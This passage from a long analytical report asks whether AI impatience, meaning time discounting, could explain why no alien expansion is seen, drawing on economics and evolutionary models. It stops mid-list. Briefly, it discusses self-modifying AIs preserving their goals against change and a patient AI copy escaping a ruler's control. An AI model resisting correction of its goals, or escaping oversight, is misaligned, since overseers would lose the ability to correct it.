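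## Whether discounting survives self-modification

An AI that can rewrite its own code can presumably also change how much it cares about the future. People who discuss advanced AI often expect that such an agent would usually soon stop discounting. If they are right, impatience can't explain why the sky looks empty, whatever its source, because most AIs would lose it before it could stop them from launching a probe.

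This expectation is based on a real defect in hyperbolic discounting, which puts an agent in conflict with its own later plans. Exponential discounting doesn't have this defect, and it would be more likely to keep an AI from expanding to other stars.

### Preference reversals

Suppose an AI gives a benefit t years away a weight of 1/(1+t), always counting t from the present. It can have either 100 units of energy in year 10 or 150 units in year 11. In year 0, the 100 units are worth 9.1 units to it and the 150 are worth 12.5, so it plans to take the 150. By year 10, the 100 units are available immediately and worth 100, while the 150 are still a year away and worth only 75, so the AI takes the 100 instead.

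The AI has learned nothing new in those ten years. It has changed its mind because the extra year of waiting reduces the weight by 8% when seen from year 0, but by half when seen from year 10. This is called a preference reversal, and an agent prone to it is not time-consistent.

People's preferences between two delayed rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) gives the example that many people would choose $50 in three years and three weeks over $20 in three years, but would choose $20 now over $50 in three weeks.

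An exponential discounter with a rate of 100% a year would never change its mind about the energy. Each year of delay reduces the weight it gives a unit of energy to 37% of what it was, so 150 units a year later are always worth 55 units at the earlier date. In year 0 it prefers the 100 units, and in year 10 it still does.

In his January 2008 blog post *Against Discount Rates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that any discount curve other than an exponential makes you "wage war against your future selves". In his example, an agent pays a dollar in 2008 to swap option B in 2010 for option A in 2011. In 2009 it pays another dollar to swap back, so it has spent two dollars and gained nothing.

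One commenter thought this was too pessimistic because an agent's earlier and later selves, like people with different preferences, could bargain or make binding commitments instead of fighting. If the agent in 2008 could foresee that its later self would undo the choice, it wouldn't spend the first dollar.

An agent with foresight avoids wasting the dollars, but its earlier self still doesn't get what it wants. In the energy example, the AI in year 0 would immediately give up as much as 3.4 units for a reliable way to make its later self wait for the 150 units.

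### Why only a constant rate avoids reversals

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz distinguished two reasons for giving a future date a particular weight. Someone might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the date is close, or because it is their birthday. As time passes, the date gets closer but remains their birthday. Strotz showed that if weights depend only on closeness, exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to a change of plan.

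The proof is short. Let D(t) be the weight at a delay of t years, with D(0) equal to 1. An agent that compares a benefit a years away with another s years after it uses the ratio D(a+s)/D(a). As time passes, a shrinks to zero but the gap s stays the same. The agent keeps the same ranking in every possible choice only if the ratio also stays the same. When the earlier benefit arrives, the ratio is D(s), so

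D(a+s) = D(a) × D(s).

If one year of delay leaves a fraction q of the weight, two years must leave q², and t years must leave q^t. This is exponential discounting at a rate of −ln q, or no discounting if q is 1. The hyperbola 1/(1+t) does not meet this requirement, because it leaves half the weight after one year and a third after two, when it would have to leave a quarter.

Exponential discounting at a constant rate is the only time-consistent kind of discounting in which weights depend on delay alone. Writers often omit the condition about delay. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, for example, describes constant-rate exponential discounting as the only time-consistent kind. Lattimore and Hutter also considered agents whose discount function changes as they age. They proved that such an agent is time-consistent if and only if its later weights are always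 its original weights multiplied by some positive number. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves all the agent's rankings unchanged.

If the later weights are not a multiple of the original ones, there is always some choice that would reveal the inconsistency. In the energy example, the AI gives year 11 about 92% of the weight of year 10 when it looks ahead from year 0, but only 50% once it reaches year 10. It will reverse its preference whenever the earlier benefit is between 50% and 92% of the later one, as it is here, where the 100 units are 67% of the 150.

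Lattimore and Hutter's theorem allows many consistent discount functions that aren't exponential, as long as the agent measures time from a fixed date. One example is an AI that cares only about what happens before 2200. Another is power discounting, with a weight of t^(−β), where t is the agent's age and β is greater than 1. The yearly discount rate is β/t. With a β of 2, the agent would discount at 20% a year at age 10 and at 0.2% a year at age 1,000.

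*Generalised Discount Functions (2017)* tested exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simple simulated environment and found that the agents behaved as the theory predicts.

### What an inconsistent AI would rewrite

Strotz argued that someone who expects to abandon their own plans can sensibly either restrict their later choices or choose the best plan among those they will carry out. His article begins with a quotation from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his sailors to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

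The ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast restrain him without changing what he wants. An AI that can rewrite itself could change what its later self wants, so it wouldn't need such restraints.

In year 0, the AI gives year 10 a weight of 1/11 and year 11 a weight of 1/12. It wants its later self to keep using these weights, so it would replace "years from now" in its discount function with "years from year 0". A commenter on Yudkowsky's post predicted that self-modifying agents would do this, replacing the variable for the present with a constant. The commenter who told Goetz that an agent might rewrite itself to count from a fixed date described the same change.

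This change fixes the reference date but doesn't abolish discounting. With a k of 1, the AI still gives year 10 only 1/11 of the weight it gives year 0. However, it becomes more patient over time, because its discount rate t years after the change is k/(1+kt). For the same k, the rate is 100% a year at first, 50% after one year, 9% after ten years, 1% after a century and 0.1% after a thousand years.

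Another reader of Goetz's post thought people would make a similar change if they could. People care more about themselves than about future generations, but hardly more about the hundredth generation than about the hundred-and-first, so they would want to favour the current generation and bind all later ones to a much longer-term policy.

Fixing the reference date can hinder expansion. The commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an agent that gives full weight to the next year, half weight to the 99 years after that, and none to anything later. If it fixed its reference date, it would stop launching probes as the 100-year cutoff approached. With a moving date, the agent and any colonies with the same goals would always care about the next hundred years, so they could spread across the galaxy in 50-year hops.

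A cutoff date might matter less if the AI serves people who look beyond it. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with a planning horizon of 1,000 years would willingly make the galaxy explode after 1,001 years. A reader answered that nobody wants to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so an AI that cared about people's wishes in the thousandth year would prevent the explosion.

An AI whose discounting was already almost consistent might not think the change worth making. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent loses little by changing its plans when its discount weights shift only slightly from one step to the next. For example, rounding errors in an exponential discount function do almost no harm.

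A mind whose parts discount at different constant rates would also be inconsistent, because its overall rate falls with delay, as in Weitzman's result. Suppose a part that discounts at 1% a year has one ten-trillionth of an AI's total weight, and the other parts discount at 100%. If the AI fixes its reference date, the patient part outweighs all the others combined after about 30 years. The impatient parts would have little reason to object, since they hardly care what happens that far ahead.

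### Why an exponential discounter would keep its rate

An AI that discounts everything at one constant rate has no time inconsistency to repair. Discounting from a fixed date instead of the present would multiply all its discount weights by the same number and change none of its decisions, so it would need some other reason to become more patient.

The usual view is that an agent able to modify itself would have a reason not to change its goals, including how it discounts the future. In a 2008 paper, Steve Omohundro argued that preserving its goals is a basic drive of any intelligent system, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this argument formally. The argument depends on the agent using its current goals to judge what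 would happen after a modification.

Suppose an AI that discounts at 100% a year considers making itself perfectly patient. Its patient successor would launch a mission whose returns arrive after 50 years. By the AI's current weights, those returns would be worth less than a millionth of the launch energy, so it should refuse the change as a waste of resources. The claim that self-modification removes discounting is therefore false for an AI whose steep, constant rate already rules out expansion.

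But a very impatient AI would also put little effort into staying impatient. At a discount rate of 100% a year, all the energy its home star will produce from year 50 onwards has a present value of about 2.3 × 10^12 joules, which a gigawatt power station generates in less than 40 minutes. The AI wouldn't use more energy than that today to prevent a change to its goals that would take effect in year 50. It would care much more in year 49, but a slow-acting fault might be difficult to remove by then. Such faults could make the AI either more or less patient, so we can't conclude from them that it would end up launching probes.

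### The same impatience on two different curves

The calculations in the rest of this comparison, including those about postponement, are this report's own. They use the same launch energy and Sun-like star as the break-even rates and leave out danger and growth at home.

Both AIs initially discount at 100% a year, one exponentially and the other hyperbolically with a k of 1. The hyperbolic AI would place an infinite value on an endless income, so its star is assumed to stop shining 10 billion years after the launch.

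| Payoff lag (years) | Value of the mission to the exponential AI (launch energy = 1) | Value of the mission to the hyperbolic AI (launch energy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.9 billion | 4.4 × 10^16 |
| 35 | 1.4 | 4.2 × 10^16 |
| 50 | 0.0000004 | 4.2 × 10^16 |
| 1,000 | 10^−419 | 3.5 × 10^16 |
| 100,000 | 10^−43,414 | 2.5 × 10^16 |

The exponential AI accepts lags of up to about 35 years, while the hyperbolic AI accepts any lag that ends before the last two and a half minutes of the star's life. Half of the value the hyperbolic AI places on its own star's future output comes from output after the first 100,000 years.

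The result doesn't depend on this exact hyperbola. Lattimore and Hutter mention a steeper version, 1/(1+kt)^β, which gives an endless income a finite value if β is greater than 1. With β = 5 and k = 0.2, the discount rate again starts at 100% a year, but the weight eventually falls with the fifth power of the delay. An AI with this curve would still accept a lag of about 36,000 years. For the AI to refuse nearby stars, the curve would have to stay close to an exponential for decades or drop to zero at some cutoff.

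### Whether the launch would keep being postponed

An AI that discounts hyperbolically from a moving reference date might approve of a mission but never launch it, because it would always prefer to launch a little later.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience (2015)* gives the example of a smoker who can endure the hardship of quitting now or die painfully later. The smoker always plans to quit later but never does. In a simpler case from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If it cares only about the current step and the next one, it always waits for the slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything.

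If the hyperbolic AI postpones a launch by a year, it halves the present value of the launch energy but loses the first year of the new star's output. With a 50-year lag, that year's output has a present value of about 42 trillion times the launch energy. The AI should therefore launch immediately, and longer postponements would be even worse.

In general, an AI with the weight 1/(1+kt) has no reason to postpone if

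F/C > k(1 + kT),

where F is the star's yearly output, C is the launch cost and T is the payoff lag. With a k of 1 and a lag of 50 years, a year's output only has to be worth more than 51 launches. In the standard case it is worth about 2 × 10^15. A launch would have to use more than a week of the Sun's entire output before postponing it became attractive. At ordinary launch costs, then, a hyperbolic AI would expand whether or not it could rewrite itself.

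Self-modification would matter for a far more expensive mission. Suppose the new star's yearly output is worth only ten times the launch cost. The AI would still much rather launch than never go, but its best plan is to wait about 15 months. After those 15 months, its best plan is to wait another 15. An AI that never noticed this pattern would postpone the launch indefinitely.

If the agent fixed its reference date, it would carry out its first plan and launch after 15 months. It could also avoid repeated postponement without rewriting itself. Its discount weights favor launching immediately over waiting more than about four years, so it would launch now if it knew that its later selves would keep postponing the mission. This is Strotz's second strategy, in which an agent considers only the plans it will actually follow.

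### Whether reflection would remove impatience

An AI might also come to think pure time preference is arbitrary and drop it. The philosopher Toby Ord says philosophers almost uniformly set its rate to zero, because they see any bias towards the present as unfair. Yudkowsky compares pure time preference to racial discrimination. He points out that at 5% a year, saving one person from torture today would justify letting 168 people be tortured a century later.

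His post also reports Carl Shulman's argument that an AI whose exponential discount function extends into the past could have reason to devote nearly all its resources to even the slightest chance of time travel. Such a function gives earlier benefits more weight than present ones. At 5% a year, a benefit delivered 1,000 years ago would count about 5 × 10^21 times as much as the same benefit today.

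These are good reasons for people not to build such an AI, but they needn't persuade the AI itself. An AI with Shulman's preference would look for a way into the past. It would conclude that its preference was mistaken only if the preference conflicted with another of its goals. Likewise, the charge of unfairness would matter only to an agent that cares about treating people at different times equally.

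Reason alone may not settle whether an AI would keep discounting, either. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) notes that common sense regards some ways of caring about time as rational and others as irrational, but that explaining why is surprisingly difficult. If philosophers struggle to show that a bias towards the near future is irrational, we can't assume that every sufficiently intelligent AI would discover that it is.

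Reflection would affect an AI more if it discounted only because it had good investments at home, since it could become more patient once its economy stopped growing.

But one of Goetz's commenters described how a practical habit of this kind could turn into a permanent preference. Agents that discount at the market rate for good reasons might build successors with that rate written into their goals. If the successors could learn about their goals only by watching their own behaviour, they couldn't tell whether the rate had ever served a further purpose. They might then keep it long after the good investments had run out.

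By contrast, an AI designed to act on its makers' considered values could drop its pure time preference if its makers, like most philosophers, rejected such a preference. Doing so would serve the goal the AI already had.

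## Whether patient agents outcompete impatient ones

An AI with a steep, constant discount rate has no reason to make itself more patient, but it could lose its resources to AIs that are already patient. Hanson raised this possibility in his first reply to Clemmensen, in September 1996. He wrote that discount rates are "evolutionarily endogenous", meaning that competition helps determine which rates become common. In a star system with many agents, he expected those whose discount rates best match the feasible rate of growth to dominate. Once the system is full and growth stops, agents with longer and longer horizons gain ground, until some of them find other stars worth colonizing.

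Eighteen days later Hanson repeated the claim and added that there were academic papers on the subject. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) named two, one about families that save for their descendants and one about investors in a market. Both kinds of research support his main idea, although selection doesn't always favour patience and can take centuries.

### Selection in biological populations

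Evolution acts on patience whenever an organism can give up something now to have more descendants later. A discount rate is stable under selection if no mutant with a different rate would leave more descendants.

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled people who save for later generations in an environment that can support only a limited population. Selection in their model favours people who act as if they maximize the undiscounted sum of wellbeing per person across all generations, but these people can still discount resources. Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving* that the rate implied by the model reflects long-run population growth. If a family's numbers grow by 1% a year, its savings must also grow by 1% a year to provide the same amount for each descendant. Hansson and Stuart used European population data since 1500 to estimate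 the rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. The rate would be zero in a population that had stopped growing.

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), Rogers reached a higher figure because children carry only half of each parent's genes. Suppose a mother can use some food now or save it for her daughter, who will receive it when she reaches her mother's current age. A rare gene for saving has an even chance of being in the daughter, so it spreads only if the food at least doubles by then. With generations of 28.9 years, that requires a return of ln 2/28.9, or 2.4% a year. Population growth would add to this, but Rogers put it near zero for most of human history. He concluded that long-term real interest rates should be about 2%, which he thought agreed reasonably well with observation.

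Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that this figure doesn't follow. They accepted that relatedness affects how much parents save, but Rogers's calculation works only if mothers make same-age transfers, in which a daughter receives the savings at the age her mother was when she set them aside. A mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter for 20 years, and a mother of 30 could do so for 30 years. For the savings to double, the interest rate must be 3.5% a year in the first case and 2.3% in the second, and a single rate can't equal both. In their worked example, mothers help their children only at other ages, so nothing ties the interest rate to ln 2. Rogers had also ignored the chance that the daughter dies before receiving anything.

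An AI that copies itself exactly avoids the halving in any case. Rogers noted that the ln 2 disappears when offspring are genetically identical to their parents, which is what Hansson and Stuart had assumed. (Hanson's 1997 post credits the halving to Hansson and Stuart, but it is Rogers's result.) Hanson expected the difference between sexual and asexual reproduction to become important as people found ways other than sex to pass on information. He expected the longer horizon of asexual reproduction to win then, and the future to belong to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability).

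### Growth and danger

Even with exact copying, the discount rate that selection favours doesn't fall to zero. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) models organisms that can reproduce sooner or later. If individuals' risks are independent, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. An organism that postpones a birth might die first. If it survives, its offspring will join a larger population and make up a smaller share of it.

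Suppose a population of AIs grows at 5% a year, after losing 1% a year to accidents. An AI that waits ten years before copying itself would have to make about 1.8 copies to match one that makes a single copy now. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of 6% a year, and a more patient AI would fall behind.

Rapid growth could therefore make steep discounting the winning strategy for a while. If AIs doubled their numbers every year, selection would favour a discount rate of 69% a year plus the annual loss rate. Losses of 2% a year would bring this to the 71% needed to rule out a mission with a 50-year lag. But if each AI needed a fixed amount of energy, the Sun's output would support such growth for only a few decades, and after t years, expansion into new territory would add growth of no more than 3/t a year.

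Whether selection favours patience once a star system fills up depends on how growth stops. If the AIs there copied themselves less often, growth would stop at a low death rate and selection would favour patience, as Hanson expected. But if they kept copying themselves as fast as ever while crowding destroyed them at the same pace, growth would stop and selection would still favour AIs that copied themselves early, before they were destroyed. This follows from Robson and Samuelson's point that a higher death rate does not change the discount rate that selection favours if birth rates stay the same, because population growth slows by the same amount.

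Even in a crowded system like this, a probe that carries copies of its sender could be worth sending. When the total population isn't growing, a copy at another star in year 50 adds as much to the sender's share of the population as a copy at home today, apart from the risk of losing the probe.

### Shared disasters

Many dangers strike everyone at once. *Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins 2013) compares two populations in which each person has an even chance of having two children or none. If the outcomes are independent, a large population stays about the same size. If everyone shares the same outcome, the population doubles each generation until a bad draw wipes it out. The average population size across all possible histories is the same in both cases, but when outcomes are shared, selection can act only in the histories without a bad draw, where the population has doubled every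 generation.

Milder disasters have a similar effect. Suppose that in ordinary years a population grows at 2% and has a death rate of 1%, but each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that kills 86% of its members. The population doesn't grow in the long run, and its average death rate, including disasters, is about 1.9%. Selection still favours a discount rate of 3%, the sum of growth and deaths in ordinary years, because a disaster that kills the same fraction of early and late reproducers doesn't change their relative numbers.

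Robson and Samuelson suggest that shared risk could help explain why people seem more impatient than evolutionary models predict. They cite estimates of human time preference as high as 12% to 20% a year, while death rates estimated from present-day hunter-gatherers range from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. Population growth averaged close to zero over two million years.

A star system that repeatedly collapsed and recovered could therefore select for steep discounting indefinitely. But the selected rate would stay at 71% only if, between collapses, the survivors either nearly doubled their numbers each year or lost a large fraction of them each year. A lineage with a colony at another star would also survive a collapse at home that ruined its rivals.

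Selection can also produce discount rates that fall with time. In Rogers's calculation, a woman of 20 discounts the next five years at 5.9% a year and benefits more than 50 years away at about 2%. She would not reverse her choices later, because the rate for each future year depends almost entirely on her age in that year rather than on how far away it is. Robson and Samuelson found that a similar result can arise when shared risks affect some ages more than others.

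### How savers gain on spenders

Even if both survive, patient agents can gain on impatient ones in a market because they save more. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that owned all the capital and impatient ones that owned none. Becker (1980) showed that the most patient households end up with all the wealth in a standard growth model. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved the conjecture for Ramsey's own version of the model, in which the most patient household owns everything after a finite time.

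The process works through the return on investment. An owner keeps saving while investments return more than its discount rate, and runs down its capital when they return less. Suppose one AI discounts at 1% a year, another at 3%, and investments at home return 5%. Both save, and as they use up the best projects, returns fall. Below 3% the impatient AI starts to consume its capital while the patient one goes on accumulating, until returns reach 1%. (If returns never fell, as Hayashi notes, each household's wealth would generally either shrink towards nothing or grow without limit.)

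The patient AI's saving also makes probes more attractive. Once home investments return only 1%, a probe to a Sun-like star can beat that return with a lag of up to 4,000 years.

How quickly the patient AI gains depends on the gap between the two discount rates. Suppose each AI has logarithmic utility, so that doubling its consumption is worth the same to it however much it already consumes. Both can buy energy for delivery in year t at a price of p(t) today. The patient AI discounts at r1 and consumes c1(t), and the impatient one discounts at r2 and consumes c2(t). Each divides its spending so that the last unit spent does equal good at every date, which requires

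e^(−r1·t)/c1(t) = λ1·p(t) and e^(−r2·t)/c2(t) = λ2·p(t).

Here λ1 and λ2 are constants that depend on how rich each AI is. Dividing the second equation by the first removes the price and leaves

c1(t)/c2(t) = [c1(0)/c2(0)] × e^((r2−r1)t).

The patient AI's consumption relative to the impatient AI's therefore grows at a rate equal to the difference between their discount rates, whatever happens to interest rates. If the patient AI discounts at 1% a year and the impatient one at 3%, a patient AI that starts with a millionth of the other's consumption catches up after about 690 years. After another 230 years, it consumes a hundred times as much. Relative wealth grows at the same rate.

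The table gives the time that an AI with a 1% discount rate needs to catch up with a less patient rival.

| Rival's discount rate | Starting with a millionth of the rival's share | Starting with a quadrillionth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 13,800 years | 34,500 years |
| 3% | 690 years | 1,730 years |
| 10% | 150 years | 380 years |
| 71% | 20 years | 49 years |

An AI impatient enough to refuse a 50-year mission would lose its lead within decades, even to a rival that started with almost nothing. A less impatient AI would stay competitive for much longer, but an AI with a 3% discount rate would still launch probes to nearby stars. Competition therefore acts fastest against the discount rates that could explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations.

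### Accurate beliefs

Markets reward accurate bets as well as patience. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied traders who follow different rules for saving and investing. According to their later summary in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a trader ends up with all the wealth if it saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as any other trader and is the only one to divide its bets according to the true probabilities.

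Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, went on to study agents who each maximize their own expected utility. They found that survival depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk, if the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds and markets are complete, meaning that agents can trade claims on every possible event at every date.

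Under uncertainty, the formula for relative consumption has one more factor, which is the probability that the patient AI gave to the events that happened, divided by the probability that its rival gave to them. Suppose some event has a 50% chance of happening each year, but the patient AI believes the chance is 40%. On average, this error lowers its consumption relative to a rival with correct beliefs by about 2.04% a year. If the patient AI discounts at 1% and the accurate rival at 3%, the error slightly outweighs its advantage in patience, and the rival outcompetes it in the very long run.

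A patient AI would have to forecast well to keep its advantage. This could be difficult if it invested in distant stars, since it might wait centuries to discover that it had been too optimistic. An AI that discounted at 71% could make far larger mistakes about next year's events and still be hurt less by them than by its impatience.

### Selling the distant future

Patient agents can send probes without owning most of a star system, because they can buy what they need from impatient owners, who place almost no value on distant returns.

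Suppose an AI that discounts at 10% a year owns the rights to a Sun-like star that will start to produce returns in 1,000 years. To this owner, all the star's future output is worth about four billionths of a joule today. To an AI that discounts at 1%, the same output is worth 5.4 × 10^31 joules, or about 40 hours of the Sun's entire output. Both AIs would gain from a sale at any price between those values. The buyer would then need 5.5 × 10^18 joules for the launch, which it could collect in about 15 milliseconds if it owned a millionth of the Sun's output.

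Competition between patient buyers would raise the star's price and give the impatient seller more of the gain. The winning bidder would still launch the probe, having bought the star to use it.

The impatient AI might also sell nearly all of its home star's lifetime output for a trivial payment. At a discount rate of 10% a year, everything the star will produce from year 500 onwards is worth about 2.3 × 10^13 joules to it now, which a gigawatt power station generates in less than seven hours. To a buyer who discounts at 1%, the same output is worth about eight months of the star's production.

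Delivery would be harder to secure. By year 500 the star's output would no longer be distant, and the seller would want to keep it. A buyer without a court or an army to enforce the sale could ask the seller to rewrite itself now so that it would hand over the star later. An AI that discounts at 10% should accept for any payment above 2.3 × 10^13 joules, because it currently places so little value on year 500. Selling launch energy avoids this problem, because the buyer can use the energy immediately.

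A patient AI might still delay a launch in the hope that somebody else would pay for it. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) examines a related problem, in which donors with different rates of pure time preference fund the same public good. A patient donor's spending affects what the others give, so if impatient donors are about to pay anyway, the patient donor may do better to invest its money and give later. But impatient AIs would contribute nothing to a 1,000-year mission, so a patient AI would gain nothing by waiting for them.

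### Conditions for patience to win

Selection can favour only the types of agent that exist. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian, who compared competition between firms to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". If every AI in a system discounted at between 80% and 100% a year, those at 80% would outcompete the others but still refuse a 50-year mission. This could happen if they were all copies of one design. But the patient minority can be extremely small at the start, so a rare copying error or a single designer with different aims could be enough to produce it.

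To keep outcompeting impatient agents, patient ones must also pass on their patience. Software can copy its discount rate exactly, but a patient person's heirs may be impatient. If AIs became less patient as they grew richer, however, the patient ones would stop outgrowing their rivals once their discount rates had risen to the same level.

The patient AI can catch up only if its savings stay reasonably safe. A loss of 2% a year that affected everyone's wealth equally would leave its relative gains unchanged, but a 2% annual tax on its savings alone would cancel its advantage over a rival that discounts at 3%. Its savings could also be seized, since a small owner with growing savings is an attractive target. If the yearly chance of losing everything were 0.1%, the patient AI would have an even chance of lasting the 690 years it needs to catch up. At 1% a year, its chance would be about one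 in a thousand.

However, an impatient majority would have little reason to seize a colony, because it would have to send its own expedition and wait for the proceeds, which is the kind of investment it refuses to make. But it could seize the launcher, or the energy for the flight, before the probe left. A patient AI with insecure property would therefore have a good reason to launch early.

Patient agents can also fail to take over when new agents keep arriving. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy in which newcomers enter with no wealth and existing agents do not plan for them. The most patient agents can end up owning all the capital, or less patient ones can keep some of it, depending on the conditions. Public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to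 the second. A patient minority could still pay for an interstellar probe in either case.

Incomplete markets can even favour traders with less accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley describe investors who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Well-informed investors may respond by consuming more now and saving less, which is the right choice for them but gradually shifts their wealth to the optimists. In a market for shares in probes, wildly optimistic AIs could therefore drive out better forecasters, and would probably launch more probes than the forecasters would have.

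All these forms of competition require more than one owner, so an AI without rivals in its star system would face no competitive pressure there to be patient.

### Why patient investors don't own everything already

If patient agents outcompete impatient ones, patient investors should already own most of the world. In the 2018 Overcoming Bias post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson asked why groups with a long view don't use high financial returns to buy future influence "on the cheap". These returns have long remained well above economic growth, which he took as strong evidence that people discount outcomes for being far in the future. Mortality could explain why individuals don't invest this way, but religions, nations and other large groups can last for centuries.

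The gap between returns and growth isn't strong evidence of impatience by itself. As the Ramsey equation shows, people with no pure time preference can still demand returns above growth if they expect to be richer later, and returns also compensate investors for risk. But this doesn't solve Hanson's puzzle. A fortune that grew at 4% in an economy growing at 2% would go from a millionth of the world's wealth to most of it in about 690 years, if returns held up. Some institutions are older than that, but none has come close to owning most of the world's wealth.

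Hanson offered three explanations:

1. Genes still control how patient cultures are. Because a child shares only half of a parent's genes, evolved humans discount by about a factor of two per generation, which he considered a fair approximation to actual financial returns.
2. People are bad at making long-term plans. Groups learned long ago not to trust such plans, or to build up stores of wealth that their own members could steal.
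3. Cultures learn slowly, and haven't yet found a reliable general way to hold assets and carry out plans over long periods.

Hanson leaned towards the third. Groups accept short-term losses for long-term gains in a few areas, such as winning converts and teaching the young. Their record with large projects is much worse. He noted that projects costing over a billion dollars, which together take up about 8% of world production, tend to run late and over budget, and usually cost more than they are worth.

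The genetic explanation relies on the halving that Robson and Szentes had criticized ten years earlier, at least as a way to predict interest rates. A reader of Hanson's post proposed ageing as a better explanation, arguing that people pass wealth to their children instead of saving it for themselves because they expect to grow old. Neither explanation would apply to an AI that didn't age and could copy itself exactly.

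Theft and bad planning could still affect AIs. A patient AI that needs other systems to manage its property for 700 years must be able to trust them, just as the sender of a probe must trust the colony to send something home. If it can't, it may stay as poor as the patient investors of human history. But it could pay for a probe in its first year, before it has had much time to lose its money.

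## Selection among colonists and between civilizations

An AI that controls its star system alone has no rivals there, so a more patient AI can't outcompete it locally. Clemmensen raised this objection on 9 September 1996, the same day Hanson brought selection into their discussion. He pointed out that Hanson's arguments and his essay on the Great Filter both assumed several superintelligences in each system.

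The essay does rely on that assumption, because its claim that a few willing colonists are enough holds only if their society is, in Hanson's words, "internally-competitive enough" for many members to hold and act on different views. A sole ruler can prevent this. Hanson suggested that a single mind might have some patient parts. Clemmensen answered that a superintelligence would probably consciously control its own architecture, so a model based on divided human minds might not apply to it. He claimed only that his scenario was plausible.

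### How coordination can stop selection

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines how a civilization might escape competitive pressure. It calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is an example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Nobody could prevent this, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

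Assadi describes three conditions that could stop such a process. Each could also protect an impatient AI:

- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage. An AI that ruled alone could stop its copies from saving for the distant future.
- Separate parties could agree to hold back and enforce the agreement themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day. Impatient AIs could similarly agree to keep patient ones out.
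- Defence could be so much easier than attack that a party could safely ignore its competitors. An impatient AI could then keep its star however powerful its neighbours became.

AI could make the first condition last a very long time. Assadi notes that AI systems don't have to age, can correct copying errors, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. So the objection seems right about competition within one star system, at least while the ruler stays in control.

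But the ruler may have to stay in control for billions of years, and a single lapse could let a patient copy escape with the means to launch a probe. If the chance of such an escape is one in a billion each year, the chance of no escape in five billion years is about 0.7%. Good error correction might make the yearly chance far smaller, but a steep discounter would have little reason to devote resources today to security in the distant future.

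### Selection between civilizations

An AI with no rivals at home may still have rivals a thousand light-years away. Assadi mentions in a note that the problem of competition returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

Patient civilizations could come to dominate without fighting anyone. Suppose a million AIs each rule one star, and only one of them is patient enough to expand. Once it has settled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it holds over 99.99% of the stars in use, even if it leaves every other AI's home system alone.

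Differences between civilizations therefore matter a great deal. If 1,000 AIs arise independently and each has a 1% chance of being patient enough to expand, the chance that none expands is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The last column of the table shows how low the probability of patience would have to be for there to be an even chance that none expands.

| Number of independent AIs | Chance that none expands, if each has a 1% chance of being patient enough | Chance of patience per AI that gives silence even odds |
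|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.069% |
| 1 million | 10^−4365 | 0.000069% |

Bostrom had said that even an unproven suggestion about what keeps the sky quiet would be very helpful. Hanson replied with his point about the remaining factor of 10^20. An argument that explains some of the silence might be far too weak to explain all of it.

### A shared cause

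Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the AIs' discount rates are independent. They would not be independent if every superintelligence reached the same conclusion about star travel, as Clemmensen supposed. If one cause made all of them impatient, having a million AIs instead of one would not make it more likely that any of them expanded.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a shared cause exists. If it doesn't, each of the 1,000 AIs has an independent 1% chance of being patient enough to expand. The chance of no expansion is then slightly over 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Someone who knew that the 1,000 AIs existed and saw no expansion should become more than 99.9% confident in the shared cause.

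However, nobody knows whether these AIs exist. If 1,000 AIs and none were equally likely at first, the silence would raise the probability that there are none to about 91%, leaving only 9% for the possibility that they exist and are all silent for a shared reason. The silence is therefore weak evidence for universal impatience.

A shared cause also needs a mechanism, as Hanson told Clemmensen. For example, civilizations might all discover the same training method, and that method might always produce agents that discount the future steeply. But one designer who used a different method could create an exception, and the evidence that training produces such agents at all is weak.

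### The race at the frontier

Once several groups of colonists are spreading out, selection acts on more than patience. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists that had been expanding for so long that only the most successful strategies remained at its front. He called a probe that could found a colony a "seed" and a place with useful resources, such as a star, an "oasis". The cycle works as follows:

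1. A seed lands at an unoccupied star. Nobody can enforce a claim in advance, so the first to arrive gets it.
2. The colony grows for s years.
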